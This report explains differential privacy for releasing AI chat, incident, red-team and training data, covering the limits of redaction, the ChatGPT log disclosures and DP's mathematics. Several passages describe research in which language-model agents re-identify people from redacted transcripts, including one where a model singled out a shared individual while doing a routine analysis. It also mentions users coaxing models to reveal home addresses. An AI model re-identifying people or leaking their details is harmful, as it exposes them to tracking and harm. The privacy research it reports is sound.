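# Differential privacy for sharing AI usage, training and incident data

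## What AI developers are asked to share, and why deleting names is not enough

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any one record in a dataset can change the probability of any published output. Computer scientists introduced it in 2006 for statistics about people, such as census tables and medical surveys, and statistical agencies and technology companies have since adopted it. AI developers hold huge numbers of conversations, some of them very intimate, that researchers, regulators and courts want to examine. DP is one way to let outsiders learn from such data while limiting what they can learn about any one person in it.

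Suppose a developer receives two requests. A public-health researcher asks how often users discuss suicide with the company's chatbot. An investigator asks what happened in one such conversation, because the user died afterwards. Both requests are reasonable, and the developer can answer both from the same stored conversations. The researcher wants a number, which any single user barely affects, but the investigator wants one person's words in the order they were typed. The traditional way to meet either request is to delete the names and hand over the text.

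### Four kinds of data

A usage log holds what a user typed, what the model replied and when, usually along with an account or device identifier and any files the user uploaded. OpenAI routinely keeps tens of billions of ChatGPT logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) lists credentials, memories, searches and payment information among the things people entrust to the company. Much of this information concerns people other than the user, such as a boss whose email the user pasted in or a student for whom a professor wants a reference. Social scientists ask for usage logs because they cannot otherwise see what people do with a chatbot. Auditors ask for them to check a developer's claims about how often its model gives harmful replies.

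An incident log records what a model, its users and its operators did before and during a harmful or unexpected event. For the investigator's request, it would hold the whole conversation, probably earlier ones with the same user, the model version, any warnings from automatic safety checks, and how staff responded. Such cases already reach the courts, and *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) mentions several lawsuits that blame users' suicides partly on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model prone to flattery. If the model was also operating computers, the log lists the systems it accessed, so it can expose a company that never used the product. Regulators want these logs under incident-reporting laws, and safety researchers want them so they can work out why the safeguards failed.

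A red-team transcript records a tester trying to make a model misbehave. The testers are often staff or contractors, and the transcript can reveal who they are and how they work. Developers tend to worry most about revealing the attack, which may keep working until somebody fixes the model. Other developers and academic researchers want the transcripts to build defences. Government testers may also want to check whether the company tested what it claims to have tested.

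Training text is the material a model learns from: web pages, books, licensed archives and, increasingly, users' conversations. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and those chats could include health data and uploaded files. Four appeared to include children's chats. So a request for training text can also be a request for usage logs. Researchers ask for training text to check whether a model has memorised the answers to a test, and copyright holders ask for it to find their own work.

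### What deleting identifiers leaves behind

De-identification means removing names and other direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, from a record. Developers mostly de-identify text with software such as Microsoft's Presidio, which scans for strings that look like an account number or the name of a person or place and replaces each one with a placeholder.

The software misses some personal information. WildChat is a public set of chatbot conversations whose curators gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to share what they typed. The curators ran Presidio over the text before releasing it. For *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) sampled 5,000 English conversations, one per internet address, from the million then in WildChat, and ran a second, commercial detector over them. It flagged something as personal information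 in over 70% of the queries.

That figure probably overstates the privacy risk, because the detector's categories included organisations, dates and quantities, many of the names belonged to fictional characters, and the detector sometimes mistook computer code for a web address. Still, when the researchers checked by hand, they found a real passport number, and access tokens for online services. They also found users trying to trick the model into revealing people's phone numbers and home addresses.

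A second finding, which has held up better, is that almost 15% of the queries mentioned a sensitive topic that such detectors do not look for, such as sexual preferences or drug use. A better detector would lower the 70% figure but not the 15%. Whether those disclosures cause harm depends on whether a reader can work out who made them.

Readers can often identify people even after names are deleted, because details that identify nobody separately can identify somebody together. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, gender and date of birth were enough to single out about 87% of Americans. A few years later Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix film ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) recount both results in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* and argue that ordinary writing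 escaped such attacks mainly because they took so much skilled work. Somebody had to read the text, guess what kind of person wrote it and search for hours.

### Language-model agents as investigators

An agent is a program in which a language model decides what to search for and read next, and it does this work cheaply. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reran the Netflix attack with agents, using instructions in plain English instead of a specially designed algorithm. They gave each agent a few of a user's ratings, with the stars and dates slightly wrong, and asked it to find that user among 1,000 anonymous records. With only two ratings, GPT-5 chose correctly 79.2% of the time. The original attack's hand-built method was correct 56.0% of the time, or 60.2% when its tolerance for wrong dates matched the errors the researchers had added, which seems the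 fairer comparison. Claude 4.5 did slightly worse than the old method, at 53.3%.

Interviews contain far more detail that an agent can use to identify someone. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which professionals talked to an AI interviewer about their use of AI, with some identifying details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. An agent with web search read each one, looked for publications that matched the project described, and rated its confidence in each candidate. Li checked the strongest candidates by hand and accepted six as matches. Some of the six were theses, which have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than half a dollar.

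Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That description of redaction seems right, but it is less clear whether the participants understood it that way, since the interviewer had told the general-workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them.

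Lermen and colleagues used a different agent to try to identify the same scientists. It named nine of the 33 who had talked about past research, but neither they nor Li could confirm the names with certainty. They also ran a test with known answers, using 338 Hacker News forum users who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, summarised each person's posts, and gave the summary to an agent, at a cost of one to four dollars a profile. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess at the rest. These users had never tried to hide their identities, so the success rate would presumably be lower among people who had.

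*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested defences most extensively. Wen and Li first searched all 1,250 Anthropic interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. They then created interviews whose subjects they knew, starting with facts about 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. A language model wrote an interview for each person that hinted at those facts, and reviewers redacted the direct identifiers. The five best configurations of model and settings named 47–48% of the subjects. Three models with publicly downloadable weights named 15–28% without searching, using only what they had learned in training.

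Wen and Li tried their defences on 143 transcripts that at least one model had already cracked:

| What the defender did | Correct identifications, average of 12 attackers |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 75.1% |
| Masked named entities with Presidio | 62.0% |
| Masked named entities, then paraphrased | 45.9% |
| Replaced true details with plausible false ones | 34.2% |
| Told the attacking model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

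After the masking, the most successful attacker still named 85.3% of the subjects. The clues were ordinary phrases that Presidio does not detect, such as a job described alongside a project and a span of years. Adding false details worked better, although several models attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and named the person anyway. False details also make the transcript partly untrue for researchers. The instruction in the last row helps only if the attacker includes it.

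Wen and Li warn that none of these percentages estimates the risk to an average chatbot user, because everybody in their set had a public presence online. Everyday chats do seem harder to trace to a person. Ko and colleagues started from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions, picked 30 conversations with private content, masked the names, email addresses and file paths, and gave the 30 to an agent together. It named one person, which the researchers could confirm because the logs came from their own group. For most of the other conversations, the agent could only narrow the user down to a broad category of people. It identified more people from old search histories in a file that AOL released in 2006. From 40 histories, all chosen because they kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, it named ten people whose identities the researchers could corroborate.

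An attacker who already has some of a person's conversations may be able to identify that person's anonymous ones without using the web. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) considered a company that knows who wrote last year's chats and wants to identify who is writing this year's anonymous ones. They turned each conversation into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then matched each new conversation to the nearest old one. At a setting where the method wrongly matched 10% of strangers to known users, it correctly linked at least one conversation for up to about 10% of known WildChat users. For people chatting with coding assistants, the figure was 50–75%, though that test had only about 30 known users. Rewriting the text to disguise its style made almost no difference.

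Re-identification can also happen unintentionally. Ko and colleagues gave agents two small tables that had exactly one person in common and asked for a routine business analysis. Claude 4.5 picked out the shared person in 70–80% of cases, depending on the kind of clue, and GPT-5 did so in no more than 25%. An auditor who gives an agent de-identified logs and asks only for a summary of trends could therefore also receive a name.

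### Two disclosures of ChatGPT conversations

Conversation text already leaves the companies that collect it. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles, and they wanted ChatGPT logs as evidence. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million "retained, anonymized" consumer logs in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. The logs covered December 2022 to November 2024, according to the law firm Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025). OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she refused because the company had not shown that users' privacy was at risk, given that the logs were de-identified and a protective order restricted what the parties could do with them.

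OpenAI had offered to search for the conversations that involved the publishers and hand over only those. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's rejection of that offer in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Ten days later, Wang called the extent of OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them and redact less, as Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). By July the publishers were asking for sanctions, claiming that OpenAI "chose obstruction" over releasing datasets and logs, according to O'Brien and Noveck (2026) in *News outlets urge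 a judge to sanction OpenAI*.

The logs went to lawyers under a court-supervised protective order, a form of controlled access. If the evidence on agents is any guide, that restriction protects users more than the masking does. The dispute over redaction also had no obvious stopping point, because cutting more text protects users better but makes the logs less useful as evidence. Redaction comes with no measure of risk that a judge could use to choose between a heavy version and a light one.

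The second case did not involve a court. In September 2026 Cox reported for the news site 404 Media that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the replies. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which retells 404 Media's findings, reports that OpenAI's contractors may also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, including hobbies, background and possibly location. If so, they receive in one place the kind of scattered clues that an agent would otherwise have to collect. Two users have since filed a proposed class action alleging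 that OpenAI misled them about how private their chats were, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

Anyone who masks a transcript has to guess what its readers will know, and the guess has to hold for as long as copies exist. Li points out that more of the scientists may become identifiable as their papers come out. Models are also getting better at identifying people. Before any further masking, a small OpenAI model from April 2025 named 42.0% of the subjects of Wen and Li's 143 transcripts, and one from July 2026 named 95.1%. Even without a model, a sister or a former colleague might recognise the person in the investigator's conversation from one remark about a funeral, and no developer could know in advance which remark to cut. This leaves open what a developer can promise the people in its data when nobody can foresee what an attacker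 will know.

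## What differential privacy promises

A developer can control how much a published result depends on any one person. To answer the public-health researcher's question about suicide, for example, the company could run the computation with a particular user's conversations in the data or after deleting them. If both computations would produce each possible answer with nearly the same probability, the published answer reveals very little about whether that user was in the data or what they typed, regardless of what the reader has learned elsewhere.

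### The definition

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of a 2006 paper, call two datasets adjacent if one contains one additional person's data and they are otherwise identical. Let M be a procedure that takes a dataset and publishes something, such as a number, a table or a trained model. M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of adjacent datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

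Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The probabilities come only from random choices that M makes, since the data stay fixed. Also in 2006, Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2006), in *Our Data, Ourselves*, added a small allowance, δ, which gives the version that most people now use:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's record can multiply the probability of any published result by at most e^ε, apart from a small excess δ. Since e is about 2.718, ε = 0.1 allows a change of roughly 10%, ε = 1 allows the probability to almost triple, and ε = 8 allows it to grow about 3,000-fold. Some papers instead call two datasets adjacent when one person's record replaces another's. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so the same procedure can have twice the ε under that convention.

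Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces a result. Suppose the researcher receives the number 1,002. Nobody can tell from the number whether the procedure was differentially private, because a company that publishes exact counts would also publish 1,002 whenever that was the true count. From an exact count, anyone who knew about all the other users could work out whether the last one was included. The guarantee depends on the probability of each number the company might have published, and on how those probabilities would have changed without that user. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with older anonymisation methods, which measured privacy on the released table itself. An auditor checking a company's claim of differential privacy therefore has to examine the code.

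The procedure also has to be random, unless it ignores the data. If a procedure without randomness gives different answers for two datasets, we can turn one dataset into the other by adding and removing one record at a time, and the answer must change at some step. At that step, one record moves the probability of an answer from 0 to 1, which no finite ε permits.

The same chain of small steps rules out perfect privacy. If ε and δ were both zero, any two adjacent datasets would give identical results, and so would any other two, including a full dataset and an empty one. The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed in 1977 that a statistic should not help anyone learn a person's data more accurately than they could without it. Desfontaines uses the chain argument in the thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* to show that no useful release can meet that standard. Any useful release leaks some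 information, and ε limits how much.

### Adding noise to a count

The Laplace mechanism is the simplest way to satisfy the definition. Suppose 1,000 users discussed suicide with the chatbot last month and the company wants to publish this count at ε = 1.

The company first finds the sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the published quantity. Each user adds either 0 or 1 to the count, so the sensitivity is 1. The company then divides the sensitivity by ε to get the scale of the noise, which here is also 1. It draws a random number from the Laplace distribution with that scale and adds it to the true count. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls off symmetrically on both sides. With scale λ, its density at y is (1/(2λ)) · e^(−|y|/λ), and about 95% of draws fall within 3λ of zero.

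So the company might publish 998.6 or 1,001.2, and 19 times out of 20 the published number would be between 997 and 1,003. At ε = 0.1 the range would be 970 to 1,030. The noise does not depend on how many users there are, so a count in the millions would be almost exact, while a count of four would be close to useless.

Suppose the company publishes 1,002. If the true count is 1,000, the noise was 2, which has density e^(−2)/2. If one of those users had been missing, the true count would have been 999 and the noise 3, with density e^(−3)/2. The first density is e times the second, the largest ratio that ε = 1 allows. Every output above 1,000 gives the same ratio, every output below 999 gives 1/e, and outputs between 999 and 1,000 give ratios between 1/e and e.

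The noise has to be scaled to the sensitivity, which is the most that one person can change the result. Desfontaines gives the example of a feedback form that each customer can use up to five times. One customer can change the total number of suggestions by up to five, so the noise has to be five times as large as it would be if each customer could use the form only once. Chatbot users can send any number of messages, so a company has to cap how many it counts from each person before it can publish a total.

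### Gaussian noise and what δ allows

Laplace noise gives δ = 0. The other common choice is the Gaussian mechanism, which draws the noise from a bell curve. Each further step from the center of a bell curve lowers the probability by a larger factor, so for outputs far enough from the true count, one record can change the probability by more than any fixed factor. Such outputs are extremely unlikely, and δ allows for them. Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues showed that for a count, with ε no greater than 1, a variance of 2 ln(2/δ)/ε² is enough to meet the guarantee. At ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, that gives a standard deviation of about 5.4, compared with 1.4 for Laplace noise.

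Gaussian noise is larger than Laplace noise for a single count, but it can be smaller when a company publishes many numbers together. Suppose it publishes 100 counts and one user can add one to each of them. The Laplace mechanism adds up the changes, so the sensitivity is 100 and each count gets noise with a standard deviation of 141. The Gaussian mechanism uses the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is 10, so the standard deviation is about 54. OpenAI uses Gaussian noise for its public statistics on ChatGPT, where one message can affect many tables.

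The usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of records. Sarwate and colleagues point out that a procedure that picks one record at random and publishes it in full has δ = 1/n. With a million users, a δ of one in a million would permit a company to publish one randomly chosen user's entire chat history. Dwork and colleagues discuss a similar scheme and reject its "lottery" philosophy, under which each person is probably safe but a few lose all their privacy.

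Gaussian noise does not fail in this way. In the example with a standard deviation of 5.4, even a draw of 40, which would practically never happen, would let one record change the probability by a factor of about 4 instead of 2.7. But a company could report the same δ for this mechanism as for one that occasionally publishes a whole record, so readers can learn little from δ unless they know which mechanism was used.

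### Why later analysis cannot undo it

Post-processing, which is any further handling of a differentially private output without the original data, cannot weaken the guarantee. For any function g and any set S of its results, g(M(D)) is in S exactly when M(D) is an output that g maps into S. The definition already limits how much one record can change the probability of that. If g makes its own random choices, the limit holds for each possible outcome of those choices, and so also on average.

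The company can therefore round 1,001.2 to 1,001, or replace a negative count with zero, without weakening the privacy guarantee. The same property means the guarantee still holds as models get better at identifying people. An agent that combines the published count with everything on the web is only applying another function to that count. The same limit will apply to its successor in ten years, provided the company never gives it the conversations themselves.

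### The definition as a guessing test

The size of ε is easier to judge when the definition is restated as a limit on how well an observer can guess, from the output, whether a particular person's record was in the data. Let q be the false-alarm rate, the chance that the observer guesses "present" when the record is absent. Let p be the hit rate, the chance that the observer guesses "present" when the record is present.

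If S is the set of outputs that make the observer guess "present", the definition becomes p ≤ e^ε q + δ. If S is the set that makes the observer guess "absent", it becomes 1 − q ≤ e^ε (1 − p) + δ. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) proved in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* that a procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if every such way of guessing satisfies both limits for every pair of adjacent datasets.

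Desfontaines describes the same limit in terms of betting odds. If δ is zero, seeing the output can multiply an observer's odds that the person is in the data by at most e^ε. An observer who starts out 10% sure gives odds of 1 to 9. The table shows the highest values the definition allows, again with δ as zero.

| ε | Highest hit rate with 1% false alarms | Highest certainty for an observer who starts at 10% |
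|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 23% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 45% |
| 4 | 55% | 86% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

An observer who ignored the output and guessed "present" 1% of the time would detect 1% of the people who are present. At ε = 1, the best possible observer does only slightly better. At ε = 4, the definition allows an observer to detect more than half of the people present. At about ε = 4.6 it allows 99%, and by ε = 8 the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing.

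These are upper limits, and a real attack may fall far short of them. For a simple count, however, an attacker can come close. Suppose an observer knows about every user except one and sees a count with Laplace noise at ε = 8. The noise is so small that the observer can guess "present" whenever the count exceeds the known total by more than about 0.5. This rule correctly detects the user 99.2% of the time when they are present, and wrongly guesses "present" 1% of the time when they are absent. Few attackers know that much, but the guarantee of differential privacy doesn't depend on how much an attacker knows.

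The table also shows why no vendor can honestly promise that differential privacy makes identification impossible. For any ε above zero, the definition supports only a statement about probabilities. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives this kind of promise as an example of the claims it should help buyers assess.

### What it does not protect

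Readers of differentially private results can still learn facts about a population and apply them to individuals. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, whom an observer knows to be a smoker. A differentially private study shows that smokers are more likely to have lung disease, and the observer concludes that Alice is at high risk. That may well harm her, but the observer would have drawn the same conclusion if she had not taken part. If usage statistics showed that most people in a certain job paste client documents into chatbots, an employer might suspect a worker in that job of doing so, even one who has never used a chatbot.

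When each record holds one person's data, differential privacy does not protect company secrets. The total number of users and the rate of harmful replies are facts about the company, and a differentially private release gives such figures accurately. Clark (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Differential Privacy*, says the method's suitability is less well understood for industry-wide statistics that combine several firms' proprietary data. Treating each firm as one record would protect the firms in theory, but the noise would have to hide the largest firm's entire contribution. With five or six firms, the total would probably not be very useful.

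Differential privacy also does not hide dangerous content. If thousands of users typed the same instructions for getting around a model's safeguards, a differentially private summary could include those instructions word for word, since removing any one user would make almost no difference to it. The guarantee applies only to what the company publishes. Dwork and colleagues assume a trusted party holds the original data, so a contractor or a court that obtains the stored conversations can still read everything in them.

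### The dispute over large ε

Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Blanco-Justicia (2020), in *The Limits of Differential Privacy*, argue that organisations keep their data useful by choosing values of ε so large that they protect almost nobody. They accept that mild noise is often enough for an average or another simple statistic. They object to using differential privacy to release or collect individual records, because the noise then has to conceal a whole record. At the usual recommendation of ε ≤ 1, the result is likely to be of little use to analysts.

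The main evidence is how companies have used differential privacy when collecting data from people's devices. Apple reportedly used ε = 6 on Macs and 14 on iPhones, and Google used values up to 9. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, is cited as saying that values as high as 14 are pointless for privacy. His view is hard to dispute, since ε = 14 allows one record to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to 1.2 million.

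Even a large ε does not always keep the results useful. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues cite an early experiment in which an image-recognition model classified 86% of pictures correctly without differential privacy, 73% at ε = 8 and 67% at ε = 2. Some researchers who trained such models also set δ near 1/n, a value at which the definition permits releasing a full record.

In an earlier and broader attack, *Fool's Gold*, Bambauer, Muralidhar and Sarathy warned lawyers and policymakers that differential privacy would usually produce "either very wrong research results or very useless privacy protections". They predicted absurdities such as average incomes in the negative millions. This can happen if, for example, a survey covers 100 people and allows for incomes of up to a billion dollars. At ε = 1, the noise in the total then has a scale of a billion dollars, so the average can easily be wrong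 by ten million. An analyst could reduce the scale of the noise in the average to $5,000 by capping incomes at $500,000 before adding them up, but the cap would understate what the rich earn.

Sarwate (2014), in *An exercise in careful misreading*, replied that Bambauer and colleagues had judged the whole definition by one mechanism, adding noise to outputs, and had ignored methods designed to address the problems they raised. He agreed with them that differential privacy is probably not the best solution for every data-sharing problem. His reply answers the objection about absurd averages fairly well. It is weaker against Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, whose objection concerns tasks that need one person's details, because no mechanism can both hide a record and deliver it.

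Cyffers (2025) offers a more recent defence in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*. Cyffers admits that the loss of accuracy can be severe, and gives a worse example than the critics did. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the best ordinary models score around 90%, while a fully private one scored 39.2% at ε = 8. But Cyffers argues that privacy risk is hard to estimate under any method, and that a large ε at least shows that the guarantee is weak, whereas people assume redaction and similar techniques are safe until somebody breaks them. This seems right, given how long the parties in the ChatGPT litigation argued over redaction without any measure of the risk.

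Cyffers also argues that a large ε can still protect people when there are many possible outputs. Suppose a procedure reports a person's favourite among 3,790 emoji, sometimes truthfully and sometimes by picking one of the others at random. The report is true 75% of the time when ε is about 9.3. A yes-or-no question reaches the same accuracy at ε = 1.1, and survey researchers have long considered that acceptable because anyone can plausibly deny their answer.

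The comparison makes the large ε look more protective than it is. On the yes-or-no question, an observer's confidence rises from 50% to 75%. With the emoji, the confidence of an observer who considers every choice equally likely rises from 0.03% to 75%, so the report reveals far more.

Research on actual attacks gives better support for using a large ε. Cyffers cites evidence that attackers cannot reconstruct the training data while ε remains small compared with the number of dimensions, even at values that would let them detect whether someone's data was included. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which examines the methods of the 2020 US census, notes that the version without δ can overestimate the risk from even extremely powerful attackers. So a model trained at ε = 8 may be much safer in practice than the table suggests. But a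 developer who relies on this is assuming that future attacks will not be much more effective than those tried so far, and differential privacy was appealing because it avoided that assumption. Developers rarely need to make it when releasing counts, because ε = 1 already gives an error of about three.

Cyffers largely agrees with the critics about Apple and calls such deployments "privacy-washing". Cyffers argues that the exact value of ε matters less than what the company includes when calculating it. Apple applied its limit separately to each day's data, so the total privacy loss of somebody who kept using the phone had no fixed limit.

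## Whose data counts as one record, and how the privacy budget is spent

The unit of privacy is what counts as one record under the guarantee. It determines which datasets are adjacent, and therefore whose influence the noise has to hide. Apple's limit covered what one person's device sent in a day. A company could apply the same ε to a single message or to everything a person has ever typed, and the latter guarantee would be far stronger.

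Google once gave researchers data on people's movements at ε = 0.66. The guarantee covered only whether one user had travelled from one particular area of about 1.3 square kilometres to another in one week, so somebody who made twenty different trips that week had much less protection than 0.66 suggests. The resulting paper did not state this unit, and Desfontaines notes in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* that readers could have taken it to be a whole person. The authors published a clarification after other researchers pointed this out.

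### Messages, conversations, users and organisations

Suppose a company protects each conversation at ε, and one user has k conversations in the data. Let D₀ be the full dataset, and let D₁, D₂, …, Dₖ be what remains as the company removes that user's conversations one at a time. Each dataset is adjacent to the next, so for any set S of outputs

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ S].

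A user with k records therefore has a guarantee of kε. This weaker guarantee for several records together is called group privacy. If the company also allows a δ for each record, the user's δ grows to δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

For a user with 50 conversations, a conversation-level ε of 1 becomes a user-level ε of 50. The user's data can then change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 5 × 10²¹, which is practically no protection. The allowance δ becomes meaningless even sooner, because if it starts at one in a million, the conversion formula gives a value above 1 by the fifteenth conversation.

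This is a worst case, and how close a user comes to it depends on what the company publishes. Suppose it publishes a count of conversations that mention suicide, with Laplace noise of scale 1. If only one of a user's 50 conversations mentions it, removing the user lowers the count by 1, and the user still has ε = 1 for that count. If all 50 do, removing the user lowers the count by 50, while the noise rarely exceeds 3. The users who mention suicide most often therefore get the least protection, and exposure would probably harm them most.

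The table takes a user with 50 conversations of ten messages each, who works at a firm with 200 such users.

| Unit protected at ε = 1 | ε for everything the user typed | ε for everything the firm's staff typed |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 500 | 100,000 |
| Conversation | 50 | 10,000 |
| User | 1 | 200 |
| Organisation | at most 2 | 1 |

The 2 arises because taking one employee out of a firm's data replaces the firm's record, which means removing the old record and adding a new one. OpenAI's public ChatGPT statistics belong in the first row, with an ε of 2 per message.

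Near and Darais (2023) argue in their draft for NIST, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, that the unit of privacy is in many ways more important than ε, and they recommend protecting whole users by default. A company can do this by counting only the first few conversations from each user, or a random few, but the total then leaves out most of what heavy users typed. Counting users instead of conversations needs less noise but can't show how often each person came back.

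Even "user" is ambiguous. Desfontaines points out that it can mean a device, an account or a household, so a person with separate work and personal accounts may face twice the stated ε. Many companies also protect a user's activity only within a fixed period. If one release protects each user's day at ε = 0.2 and another protects each user's month at ε = 3, the first hides what somebody did on a single day better. Over a 30-day month, however, the first allows a total ε of 6, so the second hides a habit better.

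### People mentioned in other people's chats

Suppose 40 employees ask a chatbot how to deal with the same manager, and the company protects each user at ε = 1. Removing everything about the manager, who may never have used the chatbot, would change 40 users' records, so group privacy gives the manager an ε of at least 40. If only one user mentions a person, that person is much better protected, because removing that user removes every mention.

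A cap would help the manager only if the company knew which conversations were about the manager. One employee types the full name, another writes "my boss", and a third pastes in an email with the signature cut off. Conversations also tend to involve several people. The draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, defines a record as all the data known to relate to one individual, and accepts that one piece of information can belong to several people's records. That definition fits the manager's case, but a developer would have to identify everybody in its logs before applying it.

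Another approach, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity, treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on whom the information is about, who passes it to whom, and what they expected when they shared it. A patient who tells a sister about a diagnosis expects her to keep it within the family. If the sister pastes it into a chatbot to ask what it means, the patient might reasonably object, regardless of what the company later publishes.

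Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, found that most research on protecting prompts ignores such differences. More than three-quarters of the 31 papers they examined proposed a single framework for every use of a language model. They studied what users send to a chatbot, but their criticism also applies to choosing what counts as one record. For example, the patient's diagnosis is in the sister's record, and differential privacy cannot represent the fact that the patient never agreed to its being there.

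### Adding up several releases

Composition is the rule for adding up the privacy losses of several releases from the same data. If two releases use independent noise, the probability of any pair of results is the product of the two separate probabilities. One record can change the first by a factor of e^(ε₁) and the second by e^(ε₂), so it can change the product by e^(ε₁+ε₂). Basic composition extends this to k releases:

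ε_total = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ, and δ_total = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₖ.

Parallel composition applies when each record can appear in only one of the releases, as when a company publishes a separate count for each age band. A record then affects only one result, and

ε_total = the largest of ε₁, …, εₖ.

Advanced composition, which Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved in 2010, uses the fact that losses partly cancel. Some results make it look as though a person is in the data, and others make it look as though they aren't. For k releases that each satisfy (ε, δ), and any extra allowance δ′ that the company chooses,

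ε_total = ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ′)) + k · ε · (e^ε − 1), and δ_total = kδ + δ′.

Suppose the company publishes twelve monthly reports at ε = 1 and δ = 0, and the same users are active all year. Under basic composition, each user's total is ε = 12, with no δ needed. Under advanced composition with δ′ at one in a million, the two terms of the bound are 18.2 and 20.6, so the total is ε = 38.8. Kairouz and colleagues later tightened the second term, which lowers the total to 23.8, still well above the 12 from basic composition.

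If the reports are counts with Laplace noise, cleverer accounting would not help much here. Half the time, the noise pushes a count upwards, and the published number is then e times as likely if the user's data is included as if it is not. The chance of this happening in all twelve of a year's reports is about 1 in 4,096. That is far higher than one in a million, so δ cannot cover it, and the total has to stay very close to 12.

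Advanced composition is useful for many releases that each have a small ε. For 365 daily reports at ε = 0.1, the total ε is 36.5 under basic composition and 13.9 under advanced composition, again with δ′ at one in a million.

The unit also affects how the privacy losses from separate releases add up. Each conversation takes place in one month (apart from the few that run past midnight on the last day), so a company that protects conversations can apply parallel composition to the twelve monthly reports and announce ε = 1 for the year, while a company that protects users would have to announce ε = 12 for the same reports.

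### An auditor's follow-up questions

A privacy budget is the total ε and δ that all releases from a dataset may use. Suppose an auditor may use ε = 1 per user on one month's logs. Ten analyses at ε = 0.1 each, an example from Near and Darais, would use the whole budget.

The auditor first asks how many users received a harmful reply about suicide. The true number is 4,000, and at ε = 0.1 the answer is usually within 30 of it, which is accurate enough. The auditor then asks how many of those users were under 18 and wrote after a particular software update. The true number is 40, and the answer could be 15 or 65. To get within 3, the auditor would need ε = 1, the entire original budget. Investigations usually move from broad questions to narrow ones, so each question needs more of the budget as the auditor gets closer to a cause.

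An auditor can save some budget by asking for a count in every age band at once, since each user falls into only one band. Waiting between queries doesn't restore the budget, because the auditor still has the earlier answers. Next month's logs contain new conversations, but mostly from the same people, so a budget that protects users has to count queries from earlier months too. Some companies reset it anyway. LinkedIn lets marketers query data about the people who see their posts, at ε = 0.15 per query. Desfontaines lists the cap as ε = 34.9 per user, per month and per analyst, so a second analyst or a second month allows another 34.9.

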